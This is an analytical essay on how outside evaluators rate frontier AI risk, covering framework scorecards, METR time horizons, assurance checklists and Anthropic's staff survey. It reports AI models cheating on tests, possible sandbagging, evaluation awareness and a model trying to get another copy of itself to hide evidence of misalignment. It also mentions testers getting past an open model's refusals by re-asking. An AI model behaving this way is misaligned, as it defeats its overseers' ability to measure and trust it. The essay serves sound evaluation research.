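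The paper uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area. A company's framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate treatment, and so on up to 100%. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider". The overall score gives equal weight to four dimensions, each scored as a weighted average of its criteria. Anthropic scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance, which gives 34% overall.

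That was the highest score. OpenAI had 33%, the Emirati company G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provisions from all 12 frameworks would reach only 51%. The weakest area was risk analysis, where such a company would reach 28%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, so an outsider who reads that a model's risk is acceptable often has no stated limit to compare it with.

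These scores can differ sharply from other ratings. SaferAI puts Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, but the Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes concrete threat scenarios and more detailed monitoring, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion. Research output and system cards, which help Google DeepMind in other ratings, don't count towards these scores. The scored documents also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged the newer policy and criticised Anthropic for weakening its commitment to pause.

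The paper discloses that SaferAI also helped G42 write the framework that came third. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so anyone can check them for bias in G42's favor. The AI Safety Index includes reviewers' written comments but not the individual grades.

The paper scores omissions inconsistently. It gives a company 0% for any subject its published framework leaves out, but gives no score to a company that publishes no framework. Six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had promised a framework in Seoul and not produced one. Scoring all six as zero would have lowered the median from 18% to 13.5%, and Cohere would no longer have been last. The Future of Life Institute did grade Mistral and Z.ai despite the missing frameworks. It gave Mistral an F for safety frameworks, and it gave Z.ai a D-, largely because of the rules China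 imposes on its developers.

### Should silence count as failure?

The way a scorecard treats missing evidence can change which company ranks higher. Suppose a scorecard has ten items of equal weight. Company A publishes evidence on all ten and averages 60%. Company B publishes evidence on four and averages 75% on those. B scores 30% if the scorecard counts missing items as zero, but 75%, ahead of A, if it leaves them out. B's actual practice could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, depending on what it does about the other six items.

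SaferAI can reasonably defend a score of 0% because it is grading public commitments, and a company that has written nothing on a subject has made no public commitment on it. Stelling and colleagues also chose criteria that they think companies ought to document publicly. On this view, 0% accurately describes the framework, but readers would be mistaken to treat it as an estimate of what the company does in private.

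Incentives are also a reason to count missing information against a company. A company knows its own practices and can often describe them easily, so if it says nothing, the truth is more likely to be unflattering. The history of xAI's framework fits this pattern. A draft contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. By then the company had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. A scorecard that ignored missing items would not have lowered xAI's score for removing them.

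The argument is much weaker where disclosure is risky. A detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help a thief, so a careful company might disclose as little as a careless one. Detailed promises can also expose a company to legal claims. Marking companies down for silence also rewards written statements, which are easy to make. Stelling and colleagues concede that a company with strong practices and a thin document can score below one with weak practices and a detailed document. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results.

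Leaving out missing items can also be defended, on the grounds that assessors should score only what they can see. The Future of Life Institute's index has no indicator for the protection of model weights because companies so rarely disclose what they spend on it, and giving all nine companies a zero would not have helped anyone compare them. SaferAI excluded system cards and research papers partly because large companies publish more of them. Concordia can say that its results depend on how models behave in tests and not on a company's communications.

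But under this rule, a company can raise its score by hiding bad results. Suppose Company B's four results were 90%, 90%, 90% and 30%. By withdrawing the last one, it would raise its average from 75% to 90% without changing anything it does. A scorecard that leaves out missing items therefore needs to penalize withdrawing evidence in some other way, or at least show how many items are missing.

The better rule depends on what the reader wants to decide. A regulator choosing whom to inspect first can reasonably treat silence as a bad sign, because the inspection will correct any mistake. Someone estimating how dangerous a model is should not, since a zero for an unanswered question adds no information about the model. A scorecard can serve both readers by showing the range and the amount of evidence together, as in "30% to 90%, with evidence on four of ten items". It can also distinguish a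 company that said it lacks a safeguard from one that did not reply and one that nobody asked. The Future of Life Institute's survey already provides much of the information needed to make that distinction.

No scoring rule can reveal the practices a company doesn't disclose. Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders would need independent audits to tell a company with good unpublished practices from one that makes promises and breaks them.

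### When outsiders have the model itself

Disclosure is a weaker guide to assurance for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them. Z.ai and DeepSeek both got an F for risk assessment in the AI Safety Index, but outsiders can test their open-weight models more freely than the closed models of the three top-graded companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. On 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months before it. AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got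 about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI concluded that the best open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

V4-Pro's safeguards barely hindered the testers, who overcame its occasional refusals by asking again a few times. A long run on the simulated network cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Opus 4.5, so an attacker could afford far more attempts with V4-Pro.

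AISI acknowledges the limits of this evidence. It made no special effort at elicitation, so it probably underestimated the open models slightly. The simulated network had no defenders, and when a model got stuck, the testers could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. The results also cover only cyber capability. Having the weights allowed AISI to do more testing, but that would have taken more time.

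A second evaluation shows how a rating can make clear that its evidence is limited. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026 it joined AISI in testing Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the two bodies could run. They based its overall cyber score on one benchmark of 41 tasks and gave it a wider confidence interval than the other models, which had taken more tests. Even that interval may be too narrow, because all 41 tasks concern one piece of software, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

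Kimi K3 also completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The best closed models completed it six or seven times. One success in ten shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but is weak evidence of how often it would. By a standard statistical calculation, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

Testing the weights also leaves out much of what determines risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most models described as open source come without their training data or training software. (Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, a developer that would have to follow it.) Without the training data, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a model learned a skill or memorised the test questions.

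Once people have downloaded the model, the developer also cannot monitor their use, trace misuse to its source or make anyone install a corrected version. Users can remove the safeguards by training the model further, and Tse and colleagues note that even training on harmless data can weaken them by accident. A test of the original model may therefore apply to few of the versions in use. Tse and colleagues recommend more cautious capability limits for releasing an open model than a closed one, since the developer cannot tighten controls afterwards.

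Outsiders can therefore have good evidence for an open model's capability score but very little for its risk rating, which also depends on who uses the model and for what. An auditor could ask the developer of a closed model for records of use, but the developer of an open model has no such records for the copies that people run themselves.

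## Pre-release tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models by METR

Anyone can test an open-weight model after its release, but testing a closed model before release requires the developer's permission. METR lists 15 model evaluations that it carried out between March 2023 and September 2026. It did 12 of them in partnership with the developer, and the other three covered Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

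From GPT-5 onwards, METR has mostly tested whether a model could speed up AI research so much that people lose control of the process. In 2025 it also tested for "rogue replication", in which an AI system obtains the resources it needs to run without people and evades attempts to shut it down. METR chose these two abilities because it thinks an AI takeover is unlikely without at least one of them, though it accepts there may be other routes.

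### The 50% time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model runs. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and does better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones.

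To estimate the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025, METR used 170 tasks, most of which it had timed by paying people to do them. It then fitted a curve relating the model's success rate to the length of the task. In simplified form, the probability that a model completes a task of length *t* is

1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*],

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR put this model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 30 minutes, which makes *k* about 0.82. The model should then have about a 16% chance of completing a 20-hour task. METR had only two tasks longer than that ready to use, and the model and an earlier snapshot of it failed all ten attempts between them. Ten failures in a row are unsurprising at those odds, but they are also nearly all the evidence there was at that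 length.

The estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes has a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Much of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects every model in a similar way. The finding that the model was slightly ahead of GPT-5, whose estimate was 2 hours 17 minutes, is therefore more certain than either estimate on its own.

### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

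In its evaluation of GPT-5, published on 7 August 2025, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was very unlikely to produce either of the two dangerous abilities. It defined "incremental" as an improvement no larger than the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5. METR later recognised that this definition could be circular because it described future progress by its result. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it instead forecast the next six months.

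A score of 2 hours 17 minutes could not support such a conclusion on its own, because the developer might know of a tool that doubles the score or might have trained the model in a way that hides some of its ability. METR therefore sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about facts that an outside tester cannot observe. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

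METR redacted some details and wording of the GPT-5 checklist, but when it used a checklist again for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it published a summary of OpenAI's answers. OpenAI stated it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities. If it had, the low score would be a product of training, and further training might restore the ability. OpenAI also stated it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, meaning reasoning towards goals its developers did not intend. A model trained under such pressure could produce a harmless-looking chain of thought whatever it was planning.

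OpenAI also said it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool its staff knew to improve performance drastically, and that they knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. The model's estimated horizon depends heavily on the scaffold. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, it was under an hour, less than half of what METR got with its own. A better scaffold that METR had never seen could have raised the estimate as much as Codex lowered it.

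OpenAI also said that it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and that a human oversaw any security-critical task the model performed. Without that assurance, METR would have had to consider whether the model could tamper with evidence about itself.

METR assumed these statements were true and did not independently verify any of them. Training records and internal test logs could confirm some of them. A statement that OpenAI knows of no contrary evidence is harder to check, because its reliability depends on how thoroughly OpenAI looked for such evidence. The checklist is still better than leaving assumptions unstated, because OpenAI has to make specific claims, and if one turns out to be false, METR and its readers know which part of the argument fails.

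### What the models' reasoning revealed

OpenAI also let METR read the chain of thought, which customers normally cannot see in full. Automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and exposed many cases of cheating. In a separate study that summer, METR found that when a model needed to reason in text to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the text that it had used the clue. This is encouraging for detecting complicated plans, but less so for detecting sandbagging, because a model might need very little reasoning to give a deliberately poor answer.

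METR gave more detail for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its staff and an automated monitor examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning. Thirty came from scenarios designed to get a model to blackmail someone, leak secrets or let someone die, and the model never took the harmful action. The monitor searched the other 51 for signs of sandbagging and flagged seven, all false alarms. In an earlier trial, the same type of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging.

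These figures allow a rough estimate of how likely the search was to miss sandbagging. If the model had written openly about sandbagging in one run out of 50, and the monitor caught 79% of such cases, the chance of finding nothing in 51 runs would have been about 44%. At one run in 20, the chance falls to about 13%. The search could have detected frequent, explicit sandbagging but could easily have missed occasional cases. METR called the sample very limited and drew no confident conclusion from it.

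Evaluation awareness further weakens the result. METR said that earlier models had shown a good deal of it, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could probably recognise a METR task fairly easily. METR had no good way to rule out deliberate underperformance, and acknowledged that it might not find direct evidence even if the model was underperforming on purpose. Some of the model's reasoning was also hard to interpret, such as a reference to "code illusions" in a passage about a possibly invalid solution to a programming problem.

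The published GPT-5 evaluation leaves out some of the information METR had. Lucas Sato, who worked on the evaluation, wrote in a forum comment that METR had removed some of the longer extracts from the model's reasoning, along with the checklist details and some context about an interim report METR gave OpenAI on 1 August. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot read the missing extracts to check whether they would interpret them the same way.

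### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks, but the published timeline shows little undisturbed testing. METR received an early snapshot on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the newer one was final. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally repeat its tests. It shared a draft report with OpenAI on 14 November.

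METR allowed the model up to 32 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, its highest limit so far, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also reviewed failed attempts and identified seven faulty tasks. Removing them raised the model's horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, but GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion. However, infrastructure problems prevented METR from comparing the scaffolds on identical tasks, and it examined the reasoning from only some of its runs.

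METR concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement. In its pessimistic forecast, OpenAI's models would reach a 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that even 20 hours, its more cautious limit, would be too low for either of the dangers it was assessing, but it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend.

The step from a time horizon to a risk rating relied on evidence that AI systems do worse in real work than on benchmarks. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. That evidence soon became dated. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondents reported that AI tools had raised the value of their work 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts the size of that effect because it is self-reported, and the programmers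 in its own trial had misjudged how AI tools affected their speed.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR generous access to GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of mid-2026. In its evaluation of 26 June, METR (2026) reports receiving the final snapshot, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's scaffold, and updated answers to a questionnaire from its four-company assessment. METR does not state how long it had for the tests.

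The measurement failed because Sol cheated. METR counts a result as cheating when the model improves it by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests it had to pass. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

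Suppose a suite has ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours, and a model solves four honestly, fails one and cheats on five. Its success rate is 40%, 80% or 90%, depending on whether the tester counts the cheating attempts as failures, leaves them out or counts them as successes. On the curve given earlier, with *k* at 0.82, these rates correspond to very different horizons.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Horizon in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
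|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 10 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | About 87 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | About 230 hours | Over 270 hours | Not given |

(The example uses invented numbers, so their closeness to METR's estimates means little. METR fits its curve to the results from the whole suite.)

None of the three ways to handle cheating is clearly right. METR normally counts it as failure, since the model did not do the task. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so this rule can understate its ability. Counting cheating as success can overstate it, because finding a flaw in a test is a different skill from, for example, building a working program. Leaving out the attempts removes all the data from several of the most informative long tasks, and would also bias the estimate if the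 model cheats mostly on tasks it can't otherwise do. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Even Sol's rank among its competitors depends on how cheating runs are scored. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while over 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. Counting cheating runs as successes raised Sol's estimate more than 20-fold, but had made much less difference for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had confirmed cheating in 14 of that model's 385 runs, and counting those runs as successes raised its horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes.

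Besides the cheating, another problem was that METR's suite had few tasks hard enough for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate falls below 50% lies beyond them and depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve. A few changed scores can then move the estimate by hundreds of hours.

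Generous access helped expose this measurement problem but did not solve it. A tester who saw only the final scores would have counted successful cheating as ordinary success and might have reported a time horizon of hundreds of hours. But even a tester who knows that a model cheated cannot tell how it would have done with an honest attempt. To find out, METR would have to repair the flawed tasks and run them again. It could also vary the instructions, since it thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

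METR nonetheless said it did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion seems reasonable, but much of the evidence for it came from OpenAI. It is also weaker than OpenAI's own rating, since the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the model below High in AI self-improvement, a lower threshold than Critical. METR's conclusion would also hold for a model that had reached High but not Critical, so it does not independently confirm OpenAI's rating.

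METR did not focus on alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend), but OpenAI had told it about incidents within the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and disclosed this behaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

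This argument has some force, because a company that reports embarrassing incidents probably has a working monitoring system. But outsiders can't infer from the incidents it catches how many it misses, and clumsy cheating is easier to catch than careful deception. Sol also reasoned at length about the test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. In 2025 METR had worried that models aware of being evaluated would sandbag, lowering their scores. Such models can also use what they learn about a test to raise their scores.

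### Ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Before the release, METR (2026) had 10 business days of API access to the model. METR tested capabilities with five tasks, far fewer than in its time-horizon suite. One was a restricted version of a popular competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments.

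METR asked whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Testing the model helps mainly with the first question. The second is about the company's past work, so answering it depends much more on information from records and staff.

METR described its evaluation as preliminary. It did not try to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies, and did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing the company's researchers, and that internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It adds that external testing produced findings "consistent with this determination". But findings can be consistent with a rating without being strong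 evidence for it, especially when the tester, like METR here, did not set out to check the threshold.

Anthropic's public announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), is easier to misread. It names METR and another outside evaluator, Frontier Design, and in the next sentence reports that the model got the best result so far on Anthropic's own automated alignment test. A quick reader could easily think METR had checked that result. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that its alignment testing still has limits.

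METR's list of updates up to 5 November 2026 includes no later pre-release evaluation. On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that were already public. The full title also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Who controls the published text

METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve both reports. The two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR says it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of the review, and that it could freely publish the parts that relied only on public information. But OpenAI would have had the legal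 right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Anthropic's terms for Opus 5.5 differed. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for the system card. METR could refuse to approve a misleading edit, but readers see only the agreed version. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, including this one, but it relies on developers for early access and free use of their models, which a developer could withdraw after an unwelcome report. Nothing METR has published suggests that this changed a conclusion, and disclosing the terms helps readers judge for themselves. An enforceable right to publish would be stronger protection than an informal understanding.

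### Which problems more access would solve

Lack of access, too little time and a test too easy to measure a model's full ability can all leave an evaluator with low confidence, but they need different remedies.

The answers on the checklist are unverified mainly because METR lacked access. It could check many of them with training records, internal test results and interviews. Assessing OpenAI's monitoring also depends on access. In June, METR said that a traditional pre-release test could not show whether models were merely learning to evade that monitoring, because that would require deep access to internal systems. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. More outside testing of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have been a good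 substitute for that work.

METR had little time to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It collected its main results after the bug warning on 12 November and shared a draft with OpenAI two days later. Deeper access would not have given METR more time. If a developer grants deeper access without extending the deadline, the tester may finish a smaller share of the work, because there is more to examine. A fixed minimum testing period, starting when the developer delivers the final snapshot, would help more than deeper access.

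The limit on what the task suite can measure is the hardest of these problems, and METR anticipated it. In 2025 it estimated this limit by combining the best result from any model on each task. This gave a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. Both figures were biased upwards because choosing the best results favoured lucky attempts. Seven months later, Sol's standard estimate had already passed the 10-hour figure.

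Access to a model cannot raise this ceiling, because METR needs longer tasks that are difficult to cheat on and people to time them. Timing one task takes 120 hours of skilled work if three people each spend 40 hours on it, and some tasks will turn out to be faulty. Access to the company can give METR other evidence, such as how much work the developer's staff now delegate to AI and how often they have to correct it. That evidence could support a judgement about the pace of AI research even when a time horizon cannot, but METR would depend on the developer's records and would have to check them.

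## Anthropic's February 2026 rating of automated research: a conclusion accepted, its evidence rejected

An outside assessor can also examine a developer's argument about a model without testing the model itself. METR did this in spring 2026 for one of the ratings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published that February under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The report rates four kinds of catastrophic risk. It rates the risk that models automate research and development (R&D) "very low", without qualification. It rates sabotage by a model and the production of known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the production of new ones low with substantial uncertainty. The unqualified rating also has the shortest supporting section, at five pages compared with 45 for sabotage.

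### The case for "very low"

Anthropic has three worries about automated R&D. A country that got far ahead in AI could turn its lead into military power or mass surveillance. Models with dangerous goals could use the technology they develop against people. And if AI automated AI research itself, progress could become fast enough to bring on many other dangers at once. Anthropic guesses that this threat is the most likely of all to transform the world. It has no agreed estimate of how likely such an outcome would be once AI could do nearly all the work.

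The rating therefore depends on AI being unable to do that work yet. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was neither at nor very close to the point of fully automating R&D in key fields, and that this was enough to consider the risk low for now. It focused on AI research, the field it understands best, and treated that as an early proxy for the others. It extended the conclusion to its other models because they were weaker.

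Most of the evidence concerns the narrower question of whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher (L4 in Anthropic's grading). This is a sensible shortcut, because a model that cannot do a junior researcher's job could presumably not replace all researchers.

Anthropic had built automated tests to rule out that ability. A low score shows that the model cannot do the job, while a high score is inconclusive and calls for closer scrutiny. Opus 4.6 scored high on most of them. It scored 0.612 on a set of small research projects, above the threshold of 0.6, which Opus 4.5 had already passed with 0.604. It made a language model's training 34 times faster, compared with four times faster for an expert's solution. On another test, where an experimental scaffold more than doubled its performance, it achieved a 427-fold speed-up, well above the 300-fold that Anthropic equates with about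 40 hours of expert work. Its failures included writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, where it passed 66% of the complex tests but needed 90%.

In the model's system card, Anthropic said that most of these tests no longer gave useful evidence and that its judgement rested "primarily" on a survey of its own staff. Its other evidence included records of internal use, in which the model failed many real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving. The pace looked steady, but Anthropic had low confidence in that estimate.

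In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed that Anthropic could release the model under its existing safeguards. But he was alarmed that a staff survey had replaced the tests, and he thought the system for making release decisions had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse.

In the system card, Anthropic called the case for ruling out the L4 threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said it expected models in the near future to cross it. The Risk Report's overview is firmer, describing Opus 4.6 as "far from" able to fully automate R&D. Some of the difference comes from the Risk Report's higher bar, since doing all of Anthropic's research is harder than doing a junior researcher's job.

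Crossing the L4 threshold would have required Anthropic to publish a case on the risks from misaligned goals, which it chose to write anyway, and to apply a security standard that it already used. A mistaken survey would therefore have changed little about how the company protected Opus 4.6, but would have removed the main support for the risk rating.

### Counting sixteen answers

Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether it was more than 50% likely that three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an L4 researcher. It included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles because earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users. Heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, but lighter users know less about what the model can do.

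The Risk Report states that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but their first answers were mixed. According to the system card, 11 thought replacement was unlikely, three thought it was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who thought it was likely or already possible, several of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that view. It reported that all five had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection.

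METR learned from summaries of these conversations that one of the five people had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Even if that is true, the answer is missing rather than negative, so the correct count is 15 negative answers after follow-up and one missing answer.

Even the count that Anthropic reported leaves room for disagreement among its wider staff. If a share *q* of such staff would answer yes, the probability that 16 people chosen at random all answer no is (1 − *q*)^16. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound:

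*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17.

If about one in six of these staff would say yes, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in 20. If anyone in the sample did say yes, the upper bound on that share would be higher than one in six.

| How to count the answers | Share answering yes | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| As Anthropic reported them (0 of 16) | 0% | 17% |
| Leaving out the missing answer (0 of 15) | 0% | 18% |
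| Treating the missing answer as a yes (1 of 16) | 6% | 26% |
| First answers, before follow-up (5 of 16) | 31% | 55% |

The follow-up is a bigger problem than the missing answer. Anthropic went back only to people whose answers implied higher risk, so it would not have found out if some of the 11 others had also misread the question. METR called this a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, although people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. The bounds also assume a random sample, and this sample was not random.

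All of these percentages measure staff opinion, not the probability that Opus 4.6 could do the job. The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each put the probability at 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who each put it at 0.1%. A larger sample would not fix this. According to METR, Anthropic later polled 130 people about Claude Mythos. If nobody in a poll of that size answered yes to the L4 question, the upper bound on the share of staff who would say yes would fall to about 2%, but every respondent could still think the probability was 40%.

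The difference matters for a risk rating. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with this ability would have a 2% chance of leading to a catastrophe. A 40% probability that Opus 4.6 has the ability then means a 0.8% risk of catastrophe, and a 0.1% probability means a 0.002% risk. Only the smaller risk could fairly be called "very low". This helps explain why METR rated the small sample a minor issue and the coarse answers a significant one.

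### METR's criteria

METR began its review on 6 March, when Anthropic sent it a confidential document with the survey questions, details of the follow-up and some results from internal monitoring. METR also drew on confidential material from its work on the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a separate risk. In May it published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) in two versions, an original and an update that anticipated corrections by Anthropic.

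For each main claim, METR considered whether Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly (adequacy of information), whether the reasoning supported the claim (analytical rigour), and whether METR itself agreed, using evidence from any source. A "significant" issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the report's key conclusion. A "critical" issue would have made METR significantly disagree with that conclusion, and it found none. The updated review gives these ratings:

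| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate R&D in key fields and is not very close | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating R&D is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
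| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agrees |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident about these limits, it will need to report more fully | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agrees |

In the original review, METR had one significant complaint about the adequacy of the information, which was the missing answer that Anthropic had counted as negative. Otherwise, METR found that the public summaries of the survey and the monitoring generally matched what it had seen in confidence. Ordinary readers could not have checked this. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave the underlying material out of the public report.

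Most of the problems concerned analytical rigour. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff in the opening that it was one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" ASL-4, the company's next safety level. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording could nudge people towards answers that understated the model's capabilities, but rated it a minor issue.

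METR was more concerned about whether anyone can answer such questions accurately. It reported that programmers in its early 2025 trial had overestimated the time AI saved them by an average of 40 percentage points. An error in that direction does not suggest that Anthropic's staff underrated Opus 4.6. But the survey also required staff to predict what the model could do with better tools, and METR especially doubted that people could judge this for a model they had used only a little. Those predictions could be wrong in either direction.

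Another problem was that the evidence concerned AI research, while the conclusion covered R&D in any field. METR thought Anthropic was probably right that AI research would be automated early, but wanted an argument for this. For example, Anthropic could have compared models with human experts in several sciences, or run trials of how much the models help people in each. METR could not settle the matter itself because it lacked expertise in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

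### Acceleration without full automation

METR's most important objection, which would hold even if the survey had been perfect, is that AI could create the dangers Anthropic described without fully automating research. AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still decide what to investigate, and this could speed up AI progress enormously.

For example, researchers might spend 80% of a project's time doing the work and 20% deciding its direction. If AI reduced the 80% to almost nothing, the project would take about a fifth as long, though the gain would be smaller if experiments had to wait for computing power. A model could do this without being able to replace a single researcher. The main weaknesses that Anthropic's staff reported in Opus 4.6 were in managing ambiguous week-long tasks and weighing the organisation's priorities, and a human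 supervisor could do both for it. All 16 staff could therefore truthfully have answered no about a model that made their laboratory several times faster.

Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry cover this possibility, since they apply to models that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic judged that its models did not meet that description, but its argument was mostly about full automation. Its direct evidence on speed was the tentative finding of steady progress and the staff's estimates of their own productivity gains. The median estimate was a 100% gain, which would offer little reassurance if such estimates were reliable. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August the company was seeing signs that its models' ability to do automated R&D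 was accelerating.

### Agreement for other reasons

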